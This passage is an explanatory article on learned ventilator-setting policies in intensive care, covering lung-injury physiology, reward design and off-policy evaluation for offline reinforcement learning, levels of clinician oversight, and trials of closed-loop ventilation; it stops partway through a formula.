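# Clinician oversight of learned ventilator recommendations and when a reinforcement-learning policy may act on patients

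## Ventilators, recorded care and learned policies

A mechanical ventilator pushes gas into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. In invasive ventilation, the gas goes through a tube in the windpipe. Theilen, Huhle and colleagues (2026) report in *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* that more than 40% of intensive-care patients need some support for their lungs. A ventilator usually provides it. Doctors and nurses adjust the ventilator's settings by hand, and the hospital's computers store them with the patient's blood test results and vital signs.

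Several research groups have trained software, including VentAI, VentPilot and IntelliLung, on such records to recommend ventilator settings. They use offline reinforcement learning, which derives a treatment rule from records of past care without trying anything on patients. A hospital could show the recommendations to clinicians, let the ventilator apply them once a clinician confirms, or let the software change the settings itself. Which of these is defensible depends on how ventilators help and harm patients, and on how much anyone can learn about a treatment from the records of patients who mostly received a different one.

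### What the settings do to a lung

Tidal volume is the volume of one breath, usually expressed in milliliters per kilogram of predicted body weight. Clinicians calculate predicted body weight from height and sex, because lungs do not grow when a person gains fat. Tidal volume times respiratory rate, the number of breaths per minute, gives the volume of gas moved per minute, which largely determines how much carbon dioxide leaves the blood. Blood oxygen depends more on two other settings, FiO2 and PEEP. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%. PEEP, positive end-expiratory pressure, is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath so that the small air sacs stay open. It is measured in centimeters of water (cmH2O), where 1 cmH2O is the pressure under a column of water one centimeter high.

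Driving pressure is plateau pressure minus PEEP. Plateau pressure is the pressure that the lungs settle at when flow stops for a moment after a breath has gone in. *Positive end-expiratory pressure titration in acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Melo and Mendes, 2026) treats driving pressure as a practical bedside measure of how far each breath strains the lung. In volume-controlled ventilation, the clinician sets the tidal volume, and the driving pressure depends on how stiff the lungs are. In pressure-controlled ventilation, the clinician sets the pressure and the volume follows.

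The ventilator settings that keep a patient alive can also damage the lungs, which is called ventilator-induced lung injury. Much of this damage comes from overstretching. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammatory failure of the lungs, fluid and collapse keep air out of large regions, so the whole breath goes into the rest. Melo and Mendes estimate that in severe cases only 200 to 500 grams of aerated tissue remain, about as much as a healthy five-year-old has. A breath of normal size for the patient's height is then far too big for the remaining lung.

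Too little pressure also does harm. Without enough PEEP, unstable air sacs close at the end of each breath and reopen on the next, and the shearing damages their lining. *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* (Merola, Battaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes how stress can rise several-fold at the border between open and collapsed lung, and how the resulting inflammation can reach the kidneys, liver and brain. But too high a PEEP overstretches the regions that were already open. It also raises pressure in the chest, which slows the return of blood to the heart and can lower blood pressure. A high FiO2 may also create free radicals that injure tissue, according to *Ventilator-induced lung injury in rat models*.

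The best-known evidence that these choices affect survival comes from *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), a trial by the ARDS Network, an American research group. Patients were randomly assigned to start at a tidal volume of 12 or 6 ml/kg. The investigators stopped the trial after enrolling 861 patients because 39.8% of the 12 ml/kg group had died, compared with 31.0% of the 6 ml/kg group, a difference of about one death for every 11 patients. The 6 ml/kg group also averaged 12 ventilator-free days (days alive and off the ventilator within the first 28), compared with 10 in the 12 ml/kg group.

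### Why nobody can simply look the settings up

The trial showed that 6 ml/kg was better than 12, but it did not find the best volume for a given patient, and the evidence for other settings is thinner. Diniz-Silva, Serpa and Ferreira (2025) compared the current American and European guidelines in *Application of new ARDS guidelines at the bedside*. Both guidelines strongly recommend 4 to 8 ml/kg. The American Thoracic Society suggests a higher PEEP in moderate to severe ARDS, while the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine makes no recommendation on PEEP. Both guidelines mention limits on driving pressure but leave the question open because large randomized trials are lacking. Even the usual plateau pressure limit of 30 cmH2O needs further study, according to *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury*.

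PEEP shows why a general rule is hard to write. If a higher PEEP keeps collapsed lung open, the lung becomes easier to inflate and driving pressure falls. But if there is little lung to reopen, the same increase stretches the parts already open and driving pressure rises. Melo and Mendes review four large trials of different ways to set PEEP. Three found better oxygenation but no fewer deaths. The fourth, ART, used very high pressures to force the lungs open and found more deaths. None of the four tested beforehand whether a patient's lungs would reopen, so benefit in some patients may have hidden harm in others.

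Huehn, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Recorded body height and sex differences in lung-protective ventilation*, cite international studies in which only 60 to 75% of eligible patients received tidal volumes within the guidelines. *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports 20 to 39% adherence to the stricter target of 6 ml/kg. Some departures from the guidelines are deliberate, because a clinician may judge the standard volume wrong for a particular patient.

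Others look more like accidents. Among the 798 patients Huehn and colleagues studied at one German hospital, the median share of tidal volume measurements at or below 8 ml/kg was 55.3% for women and 76.1% for men. When the researchers adjusted for both height and sex, the difference was associated with recorded height. Nearly half of those heights were self-reported, and the rest may have been measured or guessed. Theilen and colleagues point to staff shortages, workload and fatigue on night shifts, when patients' needs can also change rapidly.

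This variation in treatment is a reason to want software that helps. It is also the only reason the records are useful for training, because if every clinician treated every patient the same way, there would be no different treatments to compare.

### One patient, three decisions

Reinforcement learning describes treatment as a series of decisions with consequences. In an invented example, a woman 165 cm tall has pneumonia and ARDS. Her predicted body weight is 57 kg, so a tidal volume of 6 ml/kg is about 340 ml. Her clinicians keep that volume, a rate of 24 breaths per minute and an FiO2 of 60% all day, and reconsider her PEEP every four hours.

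| Time | State (selected values) | Action | Reward, scored four hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Oxygen saturation 86%, mean arterial pressure 74 mmHg, heart rate 104, PEEP 8, plateau pressure 22 | Raise PEEP to 12 | 0.68 |
| 12:00 | Oxygen saturation 93%, mean arterial pressure 70 mmHg, heart rate 102, PEEP 12, plateau pressure 24 | Raise PEEP to 16 | 0.51 |
| 16:00 | Oxygen saturation 95%, mean arterial pressure 57 mmHg, heart rate 114, PEEP 16, plateau pressure 31 | Lower PEEP to 12 | 0.68 |

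The first increase opens some lung, lowering her driving pressure from 14 to 12 cmH2O and improving her oxygenation. The second is too much, and her driving pressure rises to 15 while her blood pressure falls. The clinicians return to the previous setting at 16:00, and by 20:00 she is stable again.

The *state* is what the record contains about the patient when the decision is made. The *action* is the combination of settings chosen for the next four hours. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. The pattern in the recorded clinicians' decisions is also a policy, which researchers call the *behavior policy*. The *reward* is a number that scores what followed the action, using a formula that someone has to write.

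The rewards in the table follow a formula from Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*. It gives points for each of seven measurements that is within the range their clinical colleagues consider safe. Blood acidity, carbon dioxide and three measures of oxygen count 2 points each, and blood pressure and heart rate count 1 each, for a maximum of 12. At 16:00 the invented patient's blood pressure and heart rate are both out of range, so she scores 10/12. The formula then subtracts 1 at every step, which leaves −0.17, so that a policy gains nothing by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator to collect more points. It also adds a share of her ventilator-free days, with a weight the designers choose. If she comes off the ventilator on day 9 and survives, she has 19 such days out of 28, which adds 0.68 at a weight of 1. Training can use that figure at 16:00 on the first day because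 the record is complete before training begins.

Half of this reward's 12 points concern oxygen, although three large PEEP trials improved oxygenation without saving lives. Her plateau pressure of 31 is above the usual ceiling but doesn't directly lower the score, because the formula has no term for it. The recorded care also often falls outside the "safe" ranges. The formula rewards arterial oxygen between 55 and 80 mmHg, while the average in the training records that Theilen and colleagues describe is 101. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different reward, which includes driving pressure and a score for severity of illness. A reward expresses a medical judgment as arithmetic, and a policy trained on it can be no better than that judgment.

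The last term is the *Q-value*. It is the total reward to expect if the patient in state *s* receives action *a* now and the policy makes every later decision:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and E is the average over patients in that state. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards for the invented patient's three steps add up to 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.81 × 0.68 = 1.69. A real calculation would run to the end of her time on the ventilator and average over many patients like her. Once a program has a Q-value for every action in a state, the simplest policy recommends the action with the highest Q-value.

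### Why offline learning overrates rare actions

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves by trial and error: the program tries an action, sees what comes of it and corrects its estimate. Nobody can ethically do that with the ventilator of a critically ill patient. Offline learning starts instead from a fixed table in which each row holds a state, the action the clinicians took, the reward and the next state. For each row, the program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward

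r + γ × (the highest Q-value among all actions in the next state).

Repeating this update over the whole table many times carries information about late outcomes back to early decisions. The method goes wrong when it takes the highest value across all actions.

The row for 12:00 has a reward of 0.51. Suppose several hundred patients in a state like hers at 16:00 went to a PEEP of 12, and their records support a Q-value of 5.5 for that action. Suppose also that a single patient went to 20 and happened to recover quickly, which gives that action a Q-value of 7.5. The program uses the higher value, so its target for the 12:00 decision becomes 0.51 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.26, when the well-supported value would have given 5.46. One lucky recovery has inflated the value of the step before it, and further passes spread the error to earlier steps.

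Luck of this kind is normal. If results among similar patients have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 400 of them is typically off by 0.1, and an average over 4 is typically off by 1. Among 200 combinations of settings used on only 4 patients each, four or five will come out more than two points too high by chance alone, and a rule that looks for the highest average will find them. In trial-and-error learning, the next attempt would give a worse result and lower the estimate, but learning from stored records provides no such correction.

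Many possible combinations of ventilator settings appear rarely or never in patient records. Yousuf and colleagues divided six settings into bins, which gave 26,880 possible combinations, and only 1,870 of them (about 7%) occurred in their data. The records contain no information about the effects of the rest, but a fitted model can still return Q-values for them. Yousuf and colleagues warn that an algorithm may overestimate the value of such actions and select them, even with the penalties that offline methods add to prevent this. In a clinical example from Yu and colleagues, a policy could recommend very high inspiratory pressures merely because patients who received them survived more often in a narrow, biased subset of the records.

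This problem is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the patients or actions in the training records and those encountered in use. It can occur even when a policy recommends ordinary settings. In the training records that Theilen and colleagues describe, PEEP averages 6.6 cmH2O with a standard deviation of 2.6, while the German ARDS patients in the study by Huehn and colleagues had typical values of 9 to 10. A policy trained on the first group and used on the second would be applied to patients with sicker lungs and higher pressures than most in its records. The invented patient's PEEP of 16 is more than three standard deviations above the training average. A policy can also cause distribution shift itself if it recommends settings that clinicians rarely chose, since patients will then end up in states that are rare in the records.

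### Predicting and recommending

Hospitals have more experience with another kind of software, the risk predictor, and it is tempting to judge a treatment recommender in the same way. A predictor learns from labeled examples: these patients died, those survived. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management*, cite a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 31,291 patients, in which such models reached a pooled concordance index of 0.81 on outside data. Roughly, given two patients with different outcomes, the model assigned the higher risk to the right one 81% of the time. Anyone can check a figure like that by waiting to see who dies. (Once clinicians start to act on the warnings it gets murkier, but the principle holds.)

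A recommender outputs an action, and an action has no label to check it against. Suppose a policy would have kept the invented patient's PEEP at 12 at noon, when her clinicians chose 16. Let Y(12) be how she would have fared at 12 and Y(16) how she fared at 16. The worth of the recommendation is the difference, Y(12) − Y(16). Her record contains Y(16), but neither her record nor any other contains Y(12), because she was treated at 16 that afternoon. The hours she later spent at 12 are no substitute, since by then she was in a different state.

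The obvious remedy is to compare her with similar patients who did stay at 12, which is in effect what offline reinforcement learning does. The comparison is only as good as the match between patients. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ventilatory Parameters and Adjunctive Therapies Associated with ICU Mortality in Severe Pneumonia*, followed 2,480 ventilated patients and found that each extra cmH2O of PEEP was associated with a 4% higher rate of death, after adjusting for about thirty characteristics, including oxygenation, shock and kidney function. They do not treat this association as causal. If it were, raising the invented patient's PEEP from 8 to 12 would have increased her death rate by 17%. The association weakened when they used only patients with complete data, and they warn that unmeasured differences may remain. Patients who died had also started with worse oxygenation, which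 is itself a reason to raise PEEP.

High PEEP marks a patient in danger, whatever the reason, so including it improves a risk predictor. But a recommender trained on the same pattern could recommend lowering PEEP in the patients who need high PEEP.

Better adjustment helps only with what the records contain. The most important fact for choosing PEEP is whether the patient's collapsed lung will reopen. Yousuf and colleagues define the patient's state using 26 variables, which include blood gases, airway pressure and laboratory values but no chest imaging or test of whether the lung will reopen. A clinician who has seen the scan, or watched the driving pressure fall within minutes of a change, may choose a higher PEEP for a reason that those variables do not capture. The algorithm may therefore be unable to distinguish that patient from one whose lungs cannot reopen.

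The ARDS Network got around the problem by assigning tidal volumes at random. The patients who received 6 ml/kg were therefore like the others on average, even in things nobody had measured, and the difference in deaths could be attributed to the treatment. The trial took 861 patients to compare two values of one setting. A learned policy chooses among thousands of combinations of settings every few hours, and nobody will observe how each patient would have done under the alternatives. What must be known about such a policy before its output may affect a patient's care, and how much more must be known if it adjusts the ventilator directly instead of displaying a recommendation on a screen?

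## How much authority a system can have at the bedside

How much authority a system can have depends on what comes between its output and the patient. A wrong recommendation that nobody sees harms no one, but the same recommendation can be dangerous if a ventilator carries it out before a clinician has looked at the patient. There are five *authority levels*, defined by how directly a system's output can affect the patient.

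| Authority level | Who acts | Time to stop an error | If nobody responds | Failures that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Clinicians, who don't see the output | Unlimited | Usual care continues | Staff see the output by accident and act on it |
| Advisory | A clinician, who changes the ventilator by hand | Until the clinician changes the setting | The setting stays as it was | A clinician follows bad or outdated advice |
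| Confirm-to-apply | The ventilator, once a clinician confirms | Until the clinician confirms | The setting stays as it was, if the request expires | Clinicians confirm out of habit, or too late; a software fault sends the wrong value |
| Supervised closed loop | The device, within limits a clinician sets | The minutes between the change and the harm | The change stands and more may follow | Sensor errors reach the patient; the device compensates for a decline and so hides it |
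| Unsupervised closed loop | The device alone | None, unless the device detects the fault | The device continues until a built-in safeguard stops it | Any error its designers did not foresee can continue unnoticed |

Suppose every clinician on the ward is busy with a cardiac arrest. If the software is silent, advisory or confirm-to-apply, the other patients keep the settings they had. That may be bad for some of them, but they would face the same risk without the software. In a closed loop, the software keeps adjusting their settings, which may help or harm them.

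### One recommendation at each level

At 08:00 the invented patient with pneumonia had an oxygen saturation of 86% and a PEEP of 8, and raising PEEP to 12 helped her. In a second version of the case, her hands are cold, so the sensor on her finger reads 86% when her true saturation is 94%. She is also short of fluid, so a higher PEEP will lower her blood pressure. Raising PEEP is now a mistake, but the software still recommends 12 because nothing in its data will contradict the sensor until the next blood sample.

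In silent mode, the program writes a recommendation such as "PEEP 12" to a log, and clinicians treat the patient as they would have anyway. A researcher who later compares the log with the patient's blood sample may find that the recommendation was wrong. However, the patient also does not benefit when the program is right and the clinicians are wrong.

When a system has advisory authority, a doctor reads its recommendation on a screen and walks to the bed to change the setting. The doctor may first notice that the pulse signal is weak and move the sensor to the patient's ear. A doctor with three other sick patients may change the setting without checking, which is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Delay is another hazard, because advice calculated at 08:00 may no longer fit the patient when someone reads it at 09:30.

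With confirm-to-apply, a clinician taps a screen instead of turning the ventilator's dial. This saves perhaps a minute, but the clinician would have spent that minute at the bedside. If staff can confirm from a workstation down the corridor, nobody may notice that the patient's hand is cold. The system also has to treat no response as a refusal, because a request that took effect after ten minutes without an objection would be a closed loop with a delay. Confirm-to-apply needs a connection through which software can change the ventilator's settings, so a programming fault could send a setting of 21 instead of 12.

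In a supervised closed loop, the ventilator raises her PEEP without a clinician's approval. Her blood pressure falls over the next few minutes, and a nurse may learn of the problem only from the blood pressure alarm, with no indication that the ventilator caused it. Less blood also reaches her fingers, so the sensor may read even lower and the controller may raise PEEP again. Each adjustment would look reasonable given the reading before it. The clinician's upper limit on PEEP stops this spiral, and a limit of 12 stops it at the first step.

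Without supervision, nobody is responsible for watching for problems such as weak sensor signals. The patient depends on the designers having foreseen them and programmed the device to hold its settings when it detects one. *Fully automated life support* reports an experiment in healthy pigs in which the researchers allowed no human interaction with the therapy. Yet even they describe the purpose of automation as giving caregivers more time to think about treatment targets.

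### Ventilators that already adjust themselves

Some hospitals already use supervised closed loops for ventilation. These systems follow rules that engineers wrote and were not trained on patient records. The system in the largest trials is INTELLiVENT-ASV, from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. The company explains in *INTELLiVENT-ASV* that the clinician sets the targets and then chooses how much control to hand over.

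The clinician first enters the patient's height and sex, which the ventilator uses to calculate predicted body weight, and then picks one of four conditions: normal lungs, ARDS, chronic hypercapnia (long-standing high carbon dioxide) or brain injury. According to Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013), in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, this choice loads target ranges for two continuous measurements, oxygen saturation and end-tidal carbon dioxide (the level in the last part of each exhaled breath). The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on a critical-care review website, gives typical ranges of 92 to 96% saturation and 35 to 45 mmHg of carbon dioxide for normal lungs, with a lower saturation target of 88 to 94% for ARDS. Clinicians can override any of these ranges. For brain injury and chronic hypercapnia, they must set PEEP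 by hand while the ventilator adjusts only FiO2, so a single device can have different authority over different settings.

One controller handles carbon dioxide. In a *passive* patient, who makes no breathing effort, it raises the volume of gas moved per minute when end-tidal carbon dioxide is above the range and lowers it when carbon dioxide is below the range. In an *active* patient, who starts their own breaths, it aims for a target respiratory rate instead. It then divides the volume per minute between the size and number of breaths, using two equations from respiratory physiology, published in 1950 and 1963, that find the combinations needing the least work and the least force.

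The invented patient gets 24 breaths a minute of 340 ml. If 125 ml of each breath never gets past her airways to the air sacs, the other 215 ml is useful, which comes to 5.2 liters a minute. Delivering the same useful volume in 20 breaths would take about 383 ml per breath, or 6.7 ml/kg instead of 6. She would waste less gas in her airways, but if her lungs stayed equally stiff, her driving pressure would rise from 14 to almost 16. The larger breath would raise the pressure less in a patient with softer lungs, so the best combination of breath size and rate depends on how stiff the lungs are.

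A second controller manages oxygen. According to *Evaluation of IntelliVent-ASV® and PS-SIMV Mode Using Ultrasound (US) Measurements*, it continuously adjusts PEEP and FiO2 based on the saturation reading, using ARDS Network tables that pair PEEP levels with FiO2 levels. Clinicians set the limits. For example, the protocol for a trial after heart surgery, *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, keeps PEEP between 5 and 12.

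The ventilator can also begin to *wean* the patient, which means reducing support until she can breathe alone. As The Bottom Line describes it, the ventilator first lets carbon dioxide run 5 mmHg higher to encourage the patient to breathe, then adapts its support once it detects at least five spontaneous breaths in a row. If she breathes too little or her saturation drops, it restores the earlier support. It can then test her for about 30 minutes at minimal support, and ends the test automatically if she fails.

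Arnal and colleagues used the system on 100 patients in one French unit, for 392 days of ventilation. Hamilton Medical's research department took part in the study. The ventilator ran fully automatically 95% of the time, and the researchers recorded no safety problems. Their protocol required staff to switch off a controller under stated conditions, such as oxygen saturation staying below 85% for more than a minute. In seven patients, staff turned off the oxygen controller for a day because the saturation signal was poor. Five of the seven were in shock, a state in which too little blood reaches the tissues. In two other patients, staff turned off the carbon dioxide controller because exhaled carbon dioxide had drifted so far from the level in the blood that the blood became severely acidic. Both controllers use continuous readings in place of blood tests, and these readings became unreliable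 in some of the sickest patients.

SmartCare/PS, from the German company Dräger, has a narrower scope. It weans patients who already start their own breaths by adjusting one setting, *pressure support*, the extra pressure that the ventilator adds to each breath. Every few minutes the program compares the patient's respiratory rate, tidal volume and end-tidal carbon dioxide with a zone of comfortable breathing, which for most adults is roughly 15 to 30 breaths a minute, at least 300 ml per breath and carbon dioxide below 55 mmHg. If breathing becomes too fast, the program adds support. If the patient stays in the zone, it lowers support by a few cmH2O. Once support is low enough, the program holds it there for a test period, and if the patient copes, it displays a message suggesting that staff consider taking the patient off the ventilator. SmartCare/PS therefore controls pressure support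 in a closed loop but only advises on removing the breathing tube, which is the hardest step to undo.

### What the trials found

INTELLiPOWER tested whether INTELLiVENT-ASV is gentler on the lungs than manual control. Buiteman-Kruizinga, Serpa Neto and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, measured mechanical power, the energy that the ventilator transfers to the respiratory system each minute. Higher power is associated with worse outcomes. They calculated it as

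power (J/min) = 0.098 × respiratory rate × tidal volume in liters × (inspiratory pressure above PEEP + PEEP)

At 08:00 the hypothetical patient's power would be 0.098 × 24 × 0.34 × (14 + 8) = 17.6, slightly above the investigators' cutoff of 17 for high power.

The crossover trial enrolled 96 patients in four intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Each patient had three hours of automated ventilation and three of conventional ventilation, in random order, with half an hour between. Median mechanical power was 15.8 J/min with automation and 16.1 without, and the average difference of 0.44 could easily have been due to chance. Power fell from 19.0 to 16.9 J/min in the 45 passive patients but not in the 32 active patients, whose driving pressure rose slightly. This makes sense, since the controllers set both the rate and the volume only when the patient isn't breathing on their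 own. Serafini, Geerts and colleagues (2026) later derived power directly from the ventilator's pressure and volume curves for 38 of the passive patients and again found it lower with automation, at 15.0 J/min against 18.6 (*Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*).

The investigators based their plans for INTELLiPOWER on a non-randomized study in which mechanical power was 24.2 J/min with conventional ventilation and 18.0 J/min with automated ventilation. In the randomized comparison, that difference almost disappeared. This may be partly because 62 of the 96 patients were already on automated ventilation when they enrolled, and clinicians may have carried its settings over into the conventional period. Whatever the reason, a hospital that relied on the earlier study would have expected too large a reduction in power.

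In the passive patients, the lower power came from fewer breaths, while tidal volume rose from 6.5 to 7.0 ml/kg. *A closed-loop ventilation mode that targets the lowest work and force*, a small crossover trial in moderate to severe ARDS, found the same pattern of slower, larger breaths, with less driving pressure across the lung itself. A trial with clinical outcomes is needed to show whether this trade-off benefits patients.

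*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the results of ACTiVE, a trial at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Investigators randomly assigned adults to INTELLiVENT-ASV, the automated system, or conventional ventilation within an hour of starting invasive ventilation. They randomized 1,514 patients and analyzed 1,201, having lost most of the others because they could not obtain written consent afterward. The median number of ventilator-free days in the first 28 was 16.7 with automation and 16.3 without, a difference well within what chance could produce. The Bottom Line reports that 37.2% of patients died by day 28 with automation and 36.5% without.

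Some secondary results favored automation. Severe lack of oxygen occurred in 16.0% of the automated group and 21.1% of the conventional group, and 14.4% and 20.3%, respectively, needed rescue treatments such as turning the patient face down. Neither difference remained statistically significant after the investigators adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Ventilation quality was also better with automation, but the investigators could score it in only 13% of patients.

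ACTiVE showed that a programmed controller did about as well as attentive staff who followed a protocol and checked at least three times a day whether each patient was ready to wean. The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes the safety of closed-loop ventilation, which goes a little far. The investigators designed the trial to detect a benefit of 1.5 ventilator-free days, not to rule out harm, and the uncertainty range for the death rate runs from 14% lower to 25% higher with automation. NEJM Clinician notes that an earlier meta-analysis found shorter ventilation with closed-loop weaning, but its evidence came mostly from small studies or units with variable practices. Automation may help more where care is less consistent, but ACTiVE included no such hospitals.

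### Whether a learned policy deserves the same permission

Hospitals are allowed to let INTELLiVENT-ASV change PEEP, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has guidance on closed-loop devices. These precedents are one argument for letting a learned policy change settings too, but saving staff time is a stronger one. Merola and colleagues cite a review of 51 randomized trials in which automated ventilation reduced clinicians' workload and adjusted settings about as well as experts did. An advisory system may do little to reduce workload, because someone has to read every recommendation and then carry it out.

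*Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* argues that the computer should adjust the ventilator itself while physicians supervise and concentrate on the most severe or unusual patients, because systems that only advise leave too much room for physicians to differ. (One of its authors received research ventilators from the makers of both SmartCare and INTELLiVENT.) A learned policy might also do better than the programmed rules. INTELLiVENT-ASV adjusts oxygen mainly from a single sensor reading, whereas the IntelliLung policy uses 26 variables, including the blood gases that would have revealed the invented patient's faulty sensor.

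The permission rests on features of programmed controllers that a learned policy lacks. One of these features is that people can read the rules. *Induction of severe hypoxemia and low lung recruitability* describes an experimental closed-loop ventilator whose rules fit in a paragraph. It delivers 6 ml/kg and drops to 5 or 4 if peak pressure exceeds 30 cmH2O. If the blood's pH is below 7.30, it adds 5 breaths a minute, up to a maximum of 35. A clinician can work out the next adjustment in advance and see which cases the rules can't correct. For example, at 35 breaths a minute with a pH of 7.25, the rule for acidity can't raise the rate any further. An engineer can test that exact case before the ventilator is used on a patient.

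A learned policy is just as fixed once training ends, and anyone can feed it a patient's data and see what it recommends. But if each of IntelliLung's 26 variables had only three levels (low, normal and high), there would be about 2.5 trillion combinations. No one can check them all, and testers are least likely to try the rare ones, where learned Q-values are least reliable.

Rules that clinicians can read can still be wrong. In the study by Arnal and colleagues, INTELLiVENT-ASV chose a median tidal volume of 7.5 ml/kg for the passive ARDS patients, and many clinicians would want it closer to 6. But they can trace that choice to the equations, argue about it, and tighten a limit or switch the controller off. If a learned policy recommended 7.5, the explanation would lie in patterns across thousands of old records, possibly including the misleading patterns that make high PEEP look like a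 cause of death.

The more important difference is how soon an error shows. When INTELLiVENT-ASV raises PEEP to correct a low saturation, the controller can use the sensor's readings within minutes to check whether saturation has risen and adjust again. A false reading prevents this correction, as the patient with cold hands showed, but an accurate one lets the controller recover from a poor first choice. A learned policy may recommend a PEEP of 12 based on a prediction about ventilator-free days weeks later, which no reading taken minutes after the change can confirm or refute. The policy's reward may also include short-term measurements, as IntelliLung's does, but a clinician who saw saturation improve still could not tell whether the prediction about survival was right.

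Long gaps between decisions make this worse. If a policy reconsiders PEEP every four hours, as in the invented example, a bad setting would stay in place until noon unless someone stepped in. At 17 breaths a minute, a breath-by-breath controller has about 4,000 chances to correct itself in that time. A hospital also could not count on spotting a harmful policy from its own results, since ACTiVE needed about 1,200 patients and nearly five years of recruitment to be able to detect a difference of 1.5 ventilator-free days.

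Quick feedback shows only that a controller has hit its target, and hitting targets didn't give the patients in ACTiVE more days off the ventilator. If survival is the outcome that matters, a learned policy can be optimized for it directly, which is a good reason to develop and test such policies. It is not enough reason to let one run a ventilator now, because minute-by-minute feedback also limits the damage when a programmed rule is wrong. Without that feedback, a learned policy would need better evidence beforehand.

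Most people working on these systems propose giving them less authority than closed-loop control. Huhle, Koch and colleagues, in *IntelliLung: A human-in-the-loop AI-DSS for ICU ventilation settings*, present their system as decision support rather than control. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, find that reinforcement-learning research is moving toward designs in which clinicians interact with the system during training or use. *Artificial intelligence in critical care medicine*, a summary of an expert consensus, states that clinicians must lead the introduction of AI and that hospitals need their own oversight bodies, such as AI committees.

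Clinician oversight doesn't remove the need for evidence. The doctor at the invented patient's bedside can notice a cold hand or a falling blood pressure, but can't tell whether a PEEP of 12 will mean fewer days on the ventilator than a PEEP of 10. If the policy is wrong about that, even a careful clinician may confirm the error every time. So even an advisory system needs some evidence that its recommendations improve outcomes before anyone sees them, and at that stage the evidence can only come from existing patient records.

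## Checking the retrospective case for a policy

*Off-policy evaluation* uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used on them. Researchers mostly do it in two ways. Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose clinicians acted as the policy would have. Fitted Q-evaluation models how patients do after each action in each state, then uses that model to calculate what the policy would achieve. Both methods can produce a precise-looking number based on very few patients.

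### Weighting the patients who got the recommended care

In importance sampling, a patient's weight is the probability that the policy would have made all of her recorded treatment decisions, divided by the probability that clinicians would have made them:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Each decision contributes one factor, π(a|s)/b(a|s), to a patient's weight. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, and b(a|s) is the same probability for the clinicians' behavior policy. Suppose the policy would have raised the invented patient's PEEP to 12 at 08:00 with probability 0.8, while clinicians do so for half of such patients. At noon it would have chosen 16 with probability 0.1, against 0.4 for clinicians, and at 16:00 it would have gone back to 12 with probability 0.9, against 0.6. Her weight is 1.6 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.6, so her outcome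 counts as six tenths of a patient's.

The policy's estimated *return* is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which introduces a small bias but makes the estimate much less erratic.

The estimate can only be right if clinicians sometimes chose every action that the policy would choose, because weighting can't make up for patients who aren't in the records. It also requires *exchangeability*, which means that patients with the same recorded state had the same prospects, whichever setting they then received. Researchers also have to estimate b, because the true probability that a clinician would have picked, say, a PEEP of 16 is unknown. If their estimate is 10% too low at each of ten decisions, the patient's weight comes out 2.9 times too large.

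Many policies always recommend the same action in a given state. π is then either 1 or 0, and a single disagreement between clinician and policy removes the patient from the calculation. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended action with probability 0.3 at each of ten decisions. The probability of a full match is then 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. VentAI's developers had 11,943 records, which would contain 0.07 full matches on average, so usually none. Any match would have a weight of about 169,000. If the probability were 0.7 at each decision, the same records would contain about 337 full matches over ten decisions, but only about 19 over eighteen decisions, which is three days at four-hour steps.

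A policy that nearly always agrees with clinicians is easy to evaluate from patient records, but it can't change care much. The records provide the least evidence about the policies that differ most from current practice, which are also the ones that could improve care the most.

The *effective sample size* measures how bad the problem is. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate of the same precision. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the usual approximation is

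effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

If 1,000 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 1,000. If one patient carries half the total weight and the other 999 share the rest, it is just under 4. Suppose survivors score +100, patients who die score −100, and about one patient in six dies. The standard error of the estimated return is then roughly 73 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. That is 7 points for an effective sample size of 100 and 36 points for one of 4, on a scale from −100 to +100.

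An estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large. If clinicians gave high PEEP to patients who were already doing badly for reasons missing from the records, the estimate would be biased, and data from a million such patients would make it more precise without removing the bias.

### Estimating without full matches

Fitted Q-evaluation can learn from a patient whose care agreed with the policy only once. It starts with a rough guess at the Q-values and repeatedly updates them:

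new Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × old Q(s′, π(s′))]

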